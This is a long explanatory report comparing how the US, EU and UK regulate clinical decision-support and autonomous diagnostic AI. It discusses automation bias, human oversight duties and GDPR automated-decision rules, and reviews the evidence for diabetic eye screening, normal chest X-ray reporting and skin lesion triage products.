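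The AMA also calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Almost any scheme could claim to follow that principle, so disputes are more likely to concern who does the work and who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products.

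This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a doctor can't inspect, but less so for problems that depend on how a hospital uses the product. It is also hard to reconcile with criterion 4, which exempts a product from FDA review on the grounds that the doctor can evaluate each recommendation.

Commentators also disagree about how much new authority the FDA would need. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but that monitoring afterwards may need new authority. According to the Mondaq article on the break from the past, the whole approach would almost certainly require new legislation. If so, an agreement between the FDA and industry would not be enough.

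The FDA next plans to issue both broad guidance on generative AI and narrower documents on particular topics, according to Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, in an interview cited in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In early November the debate was still about what the agency should do, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) presented five views from the comments.

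Guidance could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that important guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency set policy through decisions on individual products. In 2020, for example, it accepted the first plans that let a manufacturer make agreed changes to an AI device, well before it had guidance on such plans. The first clear sign of how the FDA intends to use the August grid may likewise come from the authorisation of a particular product.

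### Whether independent review protects patients

Critics often object that criterion 4 lets a product avoid FDA review because clinicians can check its recommendations, even though this safeguard has performed poorly in experiments.

In its January guidance, the FDA argues that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. It cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper. This argument supports the FDA's refusal to exempt software for urgent decisions, but it doesn't show that clinicians check advice well when they have time. The radiologists and AI-trained physicians who followed wrong advice in experiments were not treating emergencies.

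But these experiments don't refute the FDA's reading of criterion 4. Many of them used image software, which is a device whether or not it meets that criterion. The explanations that failed to help clinicians judge a biased model were highlighted images, whereas the FDA recommends showing the inputs, the guideline or study behind the recommendation, and any missing data. A doctor can compare these with the patient's record. To test the FDA's reading, researchers would need to show clinicians this kind of information alongside recommendations, some of them wrong.

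Too much information could also be a problem. The FDA wants clinicians to know how the developer built and validated the software, but it warns against overloading them, and in January it added advice to show the most relevant facts first. A clinician who sees the same page of validation results with every recommendation will soon stop reading it, so a product could provide all the information the FDA recommends without anyone using that information.

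The best argument for the exemption is that without it, the FDA would have to review each program hospitals use for drug interaction warnings, vaccination reminders and lists of treatments from guidelines. Useful tools would arrive later and cost more, and reviewers would have less time for dangerous ones. A medical textbook can also contain mistakes, and no regulator approves it before a doctor relies on it. Criterion 4 is a reasonably good way to identify software that resembles a textbook.

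Criterion 4 works less well as a guarantee of safety, since the doctor may be the only person who checks the output. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If doctors catch 80 per cent of the errors, 10 wrong recommendations affect patients, compared with 40 if they catch only 20 per cent. The criterion doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it concerns what the doctor is able to review.

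The same calculation applies to the August grid. Lenz compares its axes to the probability and severity of harm, and explains that harm becomes more likely as oversight decreases. With doctors who catch 80 per cent of errors, making the program autonomous would raise the number that affect patients from 10 to 50. With doctors who catch 20 per cent, the number would rise only from 40 to 50. The supervised version would already be nearly as dangerous, so the step from supervised to autonomous action would add much less risk than its place on the grid suggests.

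The FDA could improve criterion 4 without new legislation. It already says that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their product meets the criterion. It could recommend that these tests include wrong recommendations and that developers report how many of them clinicians catch. It is considering something similar for generative devices, where its list of benchmarking topics includes automation bias. But that list would apply only to devices, so a manufacturer whose product falls outside the definition on the grounds that clinicians can review its recommendations would not have to test whether they do.

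## Where do Europe and the United Kingdom put the line?

The United States exempts some software from device law if a doctor can check its advice, but the European Union does not. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a program that helps a doctor choose a treatment is a device even if the doctor can review the whole basis of its advice. The same program can also fall under the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that computers make about people. The United Kingdom still uses older device rules and plans to replace them.

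### Classes based on harm

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. The manufacturer of class I software can declare for itself that the product meets the law. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation approved by a national authority) must carry out an assessment before the product goes on sale.

Rule 11, in an annex to the MDR, sets the class for software. If the software provides information that people use to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions, its class depends on the harm those decisions could do:

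- class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline in health
- class IIb if they could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery
- class IIa in all other cases

Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that EU guidance applies the monitoring rule only to software used solely for monitoring, because most monitoring software also informs decisions.

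Rule 11 therefore excludes software that informs medical decisions from class I, even if its role is small or a doctor must approve its output.

Read literally, the rule would put a great deal of software in class III, since a wrong decision about an infection or a blood thinner can kill. The official guidance is more lenient. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, and the current version of MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) dates from June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications in the revision but no substantive changes. As RAPS reports, the guidance combines the importance of the information with the patient's condition, as IMDRF's 2014 framework does. The resulting classes are:

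| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The guidance isn't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the MDR. A manufacturer that relies on the table therefore risks having a court read the rule more strictly.

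### One program under two laws

The program that ranks cancer drugs for an oncologist, one of the FDA's examples, is not a device under American law. It would be one in the EU, because it recommends treatment for a particular patient. Manufacturers there first have to establish whether their software is a device. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that the answer depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims the software does, not on how it works. A search engine for medical papers would not be a device, because it has no medical purpose for an individual patient.

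The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2017 in a case about Philips software for intensive care. It held that a software function that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it doesn't act on the body. The case arose under the law before the MDR, but its reasoning also fits the MDR. American law generally exempts software that gives such warnings to doctors.

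Next, the manufacturer would apply Rule 11. The oncologist uses the ranking to choose a treatment, so the program is at least in class IIa. An unsuitable cancer drug can kill the patient, or delay a better drug until it is too late, so the wording of the rule points to class III. But the table gives a lower class. For a patient in critical condition, the program is in class IIa if it only informs the oncologist and in class IIb if it guides the choice of the next treatment. Class IIb seems the best fit, since an oncologist would buy the program to guide that choice.

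On any of these readings, a notified body has to assess the program before European doctors can use it, whereas American doctors could use it without FDA review. The type of input also matters less in Europe, because Rule 11 applies in the same way whether a program analyses scans or only text.

The European approach has an advantage when doctors are poor at catching wrong advice, because someone outside the company has at least examined the evidence. But it costs more and takes longer, even for simple programs.

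### Oversight of software that runs without review

The AI Act treats AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Rule 11 therefore largely determines whether the AI Act's strictest duties apply. One of them is in Article 14, which requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

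- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

Hospitals must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.

Being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained to use AI, but they still did much worse when some of its advice was wrong. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could reasonably interpret that as requiring evidence that the overseers catch errors. Technical standards are supposed to make such duties more precise, and EU legislators postponed the duties partly because the standards were late.

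Article 14 appears to leave room for programs that report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist looking at them, as some European products do. The article requires that a person be able to override a system's output, which is difficult to square with outputs nobody sees. But it requires a person to confirm each output only when a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other biometric features, in which case two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. This implies that oversight of other high-risk systems can take place at a level other than the individual output.

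For the X-ray program, the hospital could let doctors request a human reading for any patient, give a named radiologist the power to switch the program off, and have radiologists reread a sample of the X-rays it has cleared. These measures are probably enough to comply, provided the manufacturer has built in these controls and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. They would be harder to justify for software that started an irreversible treatment, because no one could reverse the output after noticing a mistake.

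Rereading a sample is also less protective than it sounds. If the program clears 10,000 X-rays a year and misses something serious in 0.2 per cent of them, 20 patients are affected. Radiologists who reread a random 5 per cent, or 500 X-rays, would expect to find one of these errors, and the chance that they find none is:

(1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 0.37

If the error rate doubled, reviewers would expect to find two errors, but would still find none about 13 per cent of the time. The hospital could easily miss the change for a year. It would learn more by rereading the X-rays for which the program's output was least certain and by checking which patients returned with a serious diagnosis.

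### The Omnibus and the proposed device reform

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. These dates depend on which part of the Act makes a system high-risk.

| Rule | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 of the MDR | Law | May 2021 |
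| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | Law, postponed from August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | Law, postponed from August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Lower classes for some software under the MDR | Proposal | No date |
| Guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk | Draft | No date |

Taylor Wessing explains that the Commission wanted the dates to depend on a later trigger, but the final text fixes them. A device already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A manufacturer could therefore sell a program in July 2028 and avoid Article 14 for as long as it made no significant change to the design. This discourages manufacturers from making such changes to AI products, which often need updating to stay accurate.

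Some medical software may have to comply by the earlier date. Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care, and IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that the list may cover some medical devices. A program that sorts arrivals at an emergency department could be high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III, so its manufacturer would be wise to prepare for December 2027. It is less clear whether a stroke program that reorders scans counts as a patient triage system under the Act.

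The main dispute over the Omnibus was whether medical devices should remain directly under the AI Act. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move them to a part of the Act that would have applied its requirements through device law, but the final text did not adopt this change. According to Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, the choice makes no difference to what developers must do, because the same requirements would otherwise have moved into the MDR. Manufacturers can still go through a single assessment covering both laws.

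The choice does matter for notified bodies, which may now need a separate designation under the AI Act. Team-NB objects that legislators let almost two years pass without enabling national authorities to start designating notified bodies, and then extended the deadline by only one year. If too few are ready in 2028, hospitals may wait longer for new products even when manufacturers have met every requirement.

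The proposed reform of the device rules could matter more than the Omnibus. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11 of the MDR to put some software in a lower class. It also proposed the same move within the AI Act that the Omnibus later rejected. Parliament and the member states must agree before any of this becomes law. If they do, a program that dropped from class IIa to class I would no longer need outside assessment by a notified body. It would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, unless it fell under Annex III, and so would lose the duty to be designed for human oversight.

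Manufacturers also have to know whether their product counts as AI. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the industry association MedTech Europe, responding to the Commission's draft guidelines, complained of uncertainty about devices that combine fixed rules with AI. The association wants to know whether the whole device counts as an AI system or only some of its components.

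### When a score counts as a decision

Device law and the AI Act apply mainly to products, while the GDPR applies to what organisations do with personal data. The GDPR can therefore apply to a hospital that lets a decision-support product make decisions on its own. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition with exceptions, so it applies even if patients don't object.

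The Court's ruling of December 2023 in case C-634/21, known as *SCHUFA*, casts doubt on whether a hospital is legally safe just because a doctor makes the final decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to meet their payment obligations and sells the score to banks and other businesses. An applicant whom a lender had turned down for a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined the method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Makers of medical software often describe their products in much the same way.

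The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score had a significant effect even though the bank formally made the decision.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA could explain it but would have had no duty to, because it would not have made a decision. The ruling closes this gap by placing the duty on the company that has the information.

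### What the ruling could mean for medical scores

The closest medical parallel is a fixed rule attached to a score, such as the hypothetical hospital's rule of refusing artificial lung support to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. A doctor may sign the refusal, but the score determines it in practically every case, and the effect on the patient is extremely serious. Under *SCHUFA*, a court could well find that the program made the decision.

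A stroke alert is at the other extreme, because the specialist and a radiologist both look at the images themselves. Breast screening is harder to place. If a risk score alone determines whether a second radiologist reads a mammogram, that step is fully automated. But a court might not consider having one reader instead of two a significant effect on the woman when cancer detection is, on average, no worse.

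Several features of the *SCHUFA* case may not carry over to medicine. The credit agency and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a hospital often runs the software itself and answers to the patient for both the score and the treatment. The gap in legal protection that concerned the Court would then be smaller. The ruling also refers to contracts, and most treatment in a public hospital doesn't fit that description well. And a doctor usually has much more information than the score, including the patient's own account.

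The Court gave no figure for how heavily someone must rely on a score, and reliance is hard to measure. Suppose doctors follow a program's recommendation in 95 of 100 cases. If they would have made the same choice without it in 93 of those cases, the program changed only two decisions. If they would have done so in only 60, it in effect made the other 35 decisions. A hospital can't tell from its records of final decisions which of these happened.

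If Article 22 applied, hospitals would have few legal ways to let software make decisions. It allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. But if a decision is based on health data, the hospital needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals normally process health data on the ground that they need it to provide care, and that ground isn't enough under Article 22. A patient who can't speak after a stroke can't give explicit consent, so a hospital that wanted software to decide in such emergencies would need legislation.

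The ruling also conflicts with the usual ways of classifying autonomy. Liu and Liu's levels don't depend on how often doctors follow a recommendation, whereas *SCHUFA* makes the degree of reliance part of the legal test. That test better reflects who is deciding, but it creates uncertainty, because a hospital can quickly check its software's permissions but may need a study to find out how strongly its doctors rely on a score.

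*SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, because the Court decided it after the United Kingdom left the EU. The UK has also rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and tighter limits apply when it uses health data. A doctor who approves every output without reading it would have trouble showing meaningful involvement under the Act too.

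### The United Kingdom's plans

Great Britain regulates devices under 2002 rules that implemented the EU's older directives, so Rule 11 does not apply there. (Northern Ireland follows the MDR.) Much software that would need a notified body's assessment in the EU can enter the British market in class I, on the manufacturer's own declaration. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, in the National Commission's view, many AI products enter the market this way, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. The Commission also thinks some of these products may need more oversight before use.

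The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set up this National Commission in September 2025. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes broad public support for medical AI, provided that humans oversee it meaningfully. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* lists a similar finding from the Commission's 761 written responses, that AI should augment clinical decisions and not replace them. These findings describe what people want and don't show whether a human reviewer makes a particular system safer.

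The National Commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all of them on 6 October, but the law has not yet changed. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the MHRA intends to consult by spring 2027 on when software is a device and which class it belongs in. The plans include possible exemptions for some products. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* says the Commission wants clarity on when certain low-risk decision support tools are not devices.

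Britain could therefore move closer to the EU by examining more of the software now in class I, and closer to the United States by exempting some decision support. Combining the two would be sensible if the exemptions depended on the harm a wrong output could do. An exemption for any tool that a doctor can review would have the same weakness as the American one.

The MHRA also plans to consider a product's functions, design and context of use when it assesses the intended purpose, and to rely less on the manufacturer's description. This could make it harder to sell a program as merely an aid when it shows one answer and a button to accept it.

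Some software will probably stay outside the medical device rules. HTN reports that recent MHRA guidance does not class voice tools as medical devices under the current framework if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. These tools make no recommendations, but a summary that omits a symptom can still affect the next doctor's decision.

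The MHRA has been testing harder cases in the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works through regulatory problems with developers before settling on rules. The pilot began in 2024, and the MHRA concluded from it that products need monitoring after sale for changes in performance and over-reliance by users. This usefully adds to Article 14's emphasis on design, because over-reliance may develop only after months of use. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven case studies from April 2025 to May 2026, though it isn't formal guidance. The third phase will concentrate on monitoring after sale.

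The Commission's most original proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the "L-plates" on learner drivers' cars. A new model would first work under close supervision and within tight limits, then receive fuller authorisation once it had performed well in practice. For this to work, hospitals would have to record the model's original proposals as well as the final decisions. If they recorded only the final decisions, a model with attentive supervisors would look safer than it was, and the MHRA might relax the supervision that had kept patients safe.

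## When has software been allowed to reach the diagnosis itself?

Britain's staged authorisation is still a plan, but regulators elsewhere have already let a few products give a diagnosis that no clinician checks. The best-studied one looks for diabetic eye disease, another reports normal chest X-rays, and a third assesses skin lesions that might be cancer. They separate patients who need a specialist from those who don't yet need one, but don't choose treatments. The harm from a mistake therefore depends largely on what happens to the patients who aren't referred.

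### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. More than 24,000 Americans lose their sight to it each year, though early treatment can often prevent this. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of American patients with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The trial tested IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

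A member of staff at an ordinary primary care clinic can operate it after four hours of training:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each retina.
2. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are sharp, well exposed and show the right area. If they aren't, the operator retakes them, and after three failed attempts widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries again.
3. Separate detectors search the photographs for the typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits.
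4. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient, which is that the software has or has not detected "more than mild" disease.

The doctor receives the result within minutes. A patient with a positive result should see an eye specialist, and one with a negative result should be tested again in a year, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018). The doctor passes on this advice but doesn't interpret the photographs.

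Sometimes the photographs are unusable even with drops. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, requires the clinic to retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. In the trial, 10 of the 33 participants whose photographs were never good enough had the disease, a slightly higher proportion than among the other participants, so a clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would have missed all 10.

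### The pivotal trial

In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 American primary care practices. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial of its own software, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

Specialist photographers took a second set of images with a different camera to establish who had the disease. These images were three-dimensional, covered more than twice as much of the retina, and included optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. The software was therefore also judged on disease that its own photographs might not show. A nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97 per cent in an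 earlier laboratory study, where experts had graded the same photographs as the software.

In the trial, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity 90.7 per cent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent agreed with the FDA. The software gave a result for 96.1 per cent of the participants whom the experts could grade. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent. If the software had been wrong about all 40 participants without an expert grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

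The software missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. It caught everyone whose retinopathy had reached the more severe grades, but missed 3 of the 19 people in whom OCT showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight. Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, they found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by looking into the eye.

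The FDA accepted the misses partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can still catch it. It also reasoned that patients should continue to see an eye specialist as usual. The second argument is weak, because the main reason for putting the software in primary care is that many patients don't see one.

The argument about later screening is better, because disease that the software misses this year may be easier to see next year. A second test next week would probably miss it again, since results vary little between repeats. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, and 23 of them got the same answer every time.

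### Whether screening leads to care

An accurate test helps only if patients take it and act on the result. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21, who were randomly assigned either to have the AI examination during a diabetes appointment or to receive education and a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of the control group within six months. This is a real advantage, though not a surprising one, since the AI group could take the test at an appointment they were already attending.

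The trial's follow-up rates are easier to misread because they cover different groups. Of the 25 young people with a positive AI result, 16 (64 per cent) later saw an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the same 22 per cent of controls, but that figure covers the whole control group, whereas the 64 per cent covers only people who had just been told that they might have eye disease. The two percentages represent similar numbers of people, 16 and 18, but the software directed the visits towards people more likely to need them.

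Many of those referrals were still unnecessary. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs estimated a specificity of 78.9 per cent and found no missed cases. These figures imply that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. This use was also outside the product's FDA authorisation, which covered only people aged 22 and over.

Evidence from adults also favours on-the-spot testing. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviews six studies. In one, 54.5 per cent of patients at Johns Hopkins clinics with LumineticsCore kept up with routine eye screening in 2021, compared with 40.3 per cent at clinics without it, though the clinics may have differed in other ways. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, 51.5 per cent of referred patients attended their follow-up appointment when AI assisted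 the human graders, compared with 39.6 per cent when it did not.

Rahmati and colleagues also pool the studies into one odds ratio of 1.89 in favour of AI, but the individual results are more informative. The pooled figure mixes attendance at screening with attendance after a referral. It is also lower than the separate figures for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), whereas an ordinary weighted average would fall between them. The researchers think patients respond to getting the result immediately. If so, autonomy matters mainly because patients don't have to wait for a specialist to read the photographs.

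These studies measured attendance, so they don't show how often LumineticsCore is right in routine use or how much sight it has saved. It has nevertheless spread to more than 1,000 clinics by its manufacturer's count, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. Two other companies, AEYE Health and Eyenuk, have products in the regulatory class that IDx-DR created. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reported on three pivotal studies of AEYE's system with more than 1,200 patients. Digital Diagnostics has tested a version of LumineticsCore that uses a cheaper handheld camera and one photograph per eye (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). This could reach more clinics, but each photograph covers less of the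 retina.

### Normal chest X-rays

Oxipit's ChestLink received European certification in 2022 for reporting chest X-rays that show no abnormality. It is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. If the software classifies a film as normal with enough confidence, it issues the report itself. Every other film goes to a radiologist, even if it is probably normal. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, a radiologist still read every mammogram.

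Autonomous reporting of normal X-rays is attractive where radiologists are scarce. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that Britain has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs and that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. But to be safe, the software must clear a film only when it is very likely to be normal, which limits how much work it can remove. In the studies they cite, thresholds chosen for autonomous use gave sensitivities above 99 per cent but specificities between 28 and 67 per cent, so the software still sent 33 to 72 per cent of normal films to a radiologist.

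How much work this saves and how safe it is also depend on where the films come from. A Danish hospital study cited in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* found a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent and a specificity of 28.0 per cent. About 28 per cent of its films were normal. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 films from that hospital population and 1,000 from a hypothetical clinic where 80 per cent are normal.

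| | Danish study population | Hypothetical clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Normal films cleared | 78 | 224 |
| Abnormal films cleared by mistake | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Share of all films removed from the radiologists' work | 8% | 23% |
| Share of cleared films that are abnormal | 7.6% | 0.8% |

So even with a sensitivity of 99 per cent, about one cleared film in 13 in the hospital population would show some abnormality, though many of these abnormalities might be minor. The software would do more good and less harm in the clinic if it were equally accurate there.

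A less cautious program saves radiologists more work but misses more abnormal films. In a British evaluation of another product, the software cleared 346 of 458 normal films and 2 of 64 abnormal ones (about 3 per cent). This would have cut the radiologists' work by two thirds.

Without such caution, software can miss many abnormalities, as an independent test of ChestEye, Oxipit's more general detection program, shows. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* covered 1,470 patients. ChestEye reported no findings on 93 of the 263 films that had them. It also missed nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer, on 29 of the 65 films that had them. We can infer little about ChestLink's own error rate from these figures, but they are a good reason not to assume that a company's detection software can also sign off normal films.

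Developers and hospitals also have to agree on what "normal" means. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition. Some studies count a film as normal only if it shows no abnormality, while others accept minor or long-standing changes, such as an old healed fracture. The looser definition lets the software clear more films, but someone has to decide which changes are harmless, and the answer may depend on the patient.

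A normal X-ray doesn't always rule out the need for further tests. A lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the imaging request can recommend the scan, but a program that analyses only the image lacks the history needed to do so. British radiation rules define a report as a clinical evaluation that includes the implications of the findings. They currently require a human to sign it, so autonomous reporting is unlawful in Britain. The public may not be ready for it either. In one survey, 80 per cent of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5 per cent supported its autonomous use.

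European certification allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink for autonomous reporting, but doesn't show that hospitals use it that way. Nash and colleagues treat the certificate as a precedent for Britain but don't name a hospital where the software reports X-rays on its own. Results from such a hospital would be more useful than another test on stored X-rays.

### Skin lesions

England's National Health Service (NHS) aims for a specialist to see patients within two weeks if their family doctor suspects skin cancer. This urgent pathway receives more than 500,000 referrals a year, but only 6.5 per cent lead to a diagnosis of skin cancer, according to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*. About a quarter of melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, are found in patients referred as non-urgent. Clearing harmless lesions from the urgent queue could also help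 these patients.

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), from the British company Skin Analytics, is meant to reach a diagnosis itself. A health worker photographs the lesion through a magnifying instrument, and DERM returns a suspected diagnosis, such as melanoma, another skin cancer, a precancerous condition or a harmless lesion. In the autonomous version of the pathway, people whose lesions DERM classifies as harmless leave the urgent queue without a dermatologist looking at the photograph, and the others go on to a dermatologist.

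DERM does not assess every referral. The exclusions listed in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, a study from North West England, include patients under 18, people with four or more lesions, and lesions that are large, ulcerated, covered by hair or tattoos, or on the palms, soles or genitals. These exclusions make mistakes less likely, but they also mean that DERM's accuracy figures apply only to the lesions it is allowed to assess.

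Suppose a program detects 95 per cent of cancers and clears 60 per cent of harmless lesions. Among 1,000 eligible patients, 65 of whom have cancer, it would clear 561 correctly and about 3 wrongly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the 65 cancers a dermatologist would have missed from the same photographs, and on how soon someone would re-examine the 3 patients.

DERM was a class II device when Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, commented on its early results from two NHS trusts. They noted that the algorithm had changed partway through, so the data cover two versions. DERM now has European certification in class III, the highest risk class (NHS England, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*). In the United States, by contrast, the FDA (2026) has moved optical devices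 for detecting melanoma from its highest class to the middle one. The American and European classes don't correspond exactly, and neither determines whether a doctor has to check the result.

Certification also didn't settle whether the NHS should use DERM. That advice comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. A draft, NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before any use. The final guidance, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), instead allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. NICE attaches several conditions:

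- A health professional must review the case of anyone with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin.
- Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly.
- The company must show each year that it is collecting the evidence, or NICE may withdraw the guidance.

NICE found that DERM may identify cancer about as accurately as a dermatologist working in person or from photographs. It was less sure that the software would free up dermatologists' time, which is the main reason to use it. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

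The human review for patients with black or brown skin is sensible because the software is least proven for them. It also produces the evidence NICE lacks, since each case gets a human opinion to compare with DERM's result. But these patients may wait longer for an answer than patients with white skin.

Hospitals may start by having a dermatologist check DERM's results and drop the check later. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that NHS guidance from December 2025 recommends autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". This test is vague, because a hospital could become confident by comparing hundreds of results with biopsies or just by receiving no complaints.

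### What made autonomy acceptable

Four conditions recur in these products, although each product meets them to a different degree.

| | LumineticsCore | ChestLink | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Does this adult with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy? | Is this film free of abnormality? | Is this lesion cancerous, precancerous or harmless? |
| Independent standard of truth | Better images, graded by three experts | Usually radiologists' readings | Biopsy for suspicious lesions; usually a dermatologist's opinion for the rest |
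| Safe default after a negative result | Another test in a year | None built in; the referring doctor can ask for a reading | Care outside the urgent pathway |
| Human destination for doubtful cases | Eye specialist | Radiologist | Dermatologist |

Calling a chest X-ray normal is a broad task, because ChestLink has to rule out every disease the film can show, whereas LumineticsCore looks for only one. Oxipit compensates by having ChestLink report only the films that are easiest for it to classify.

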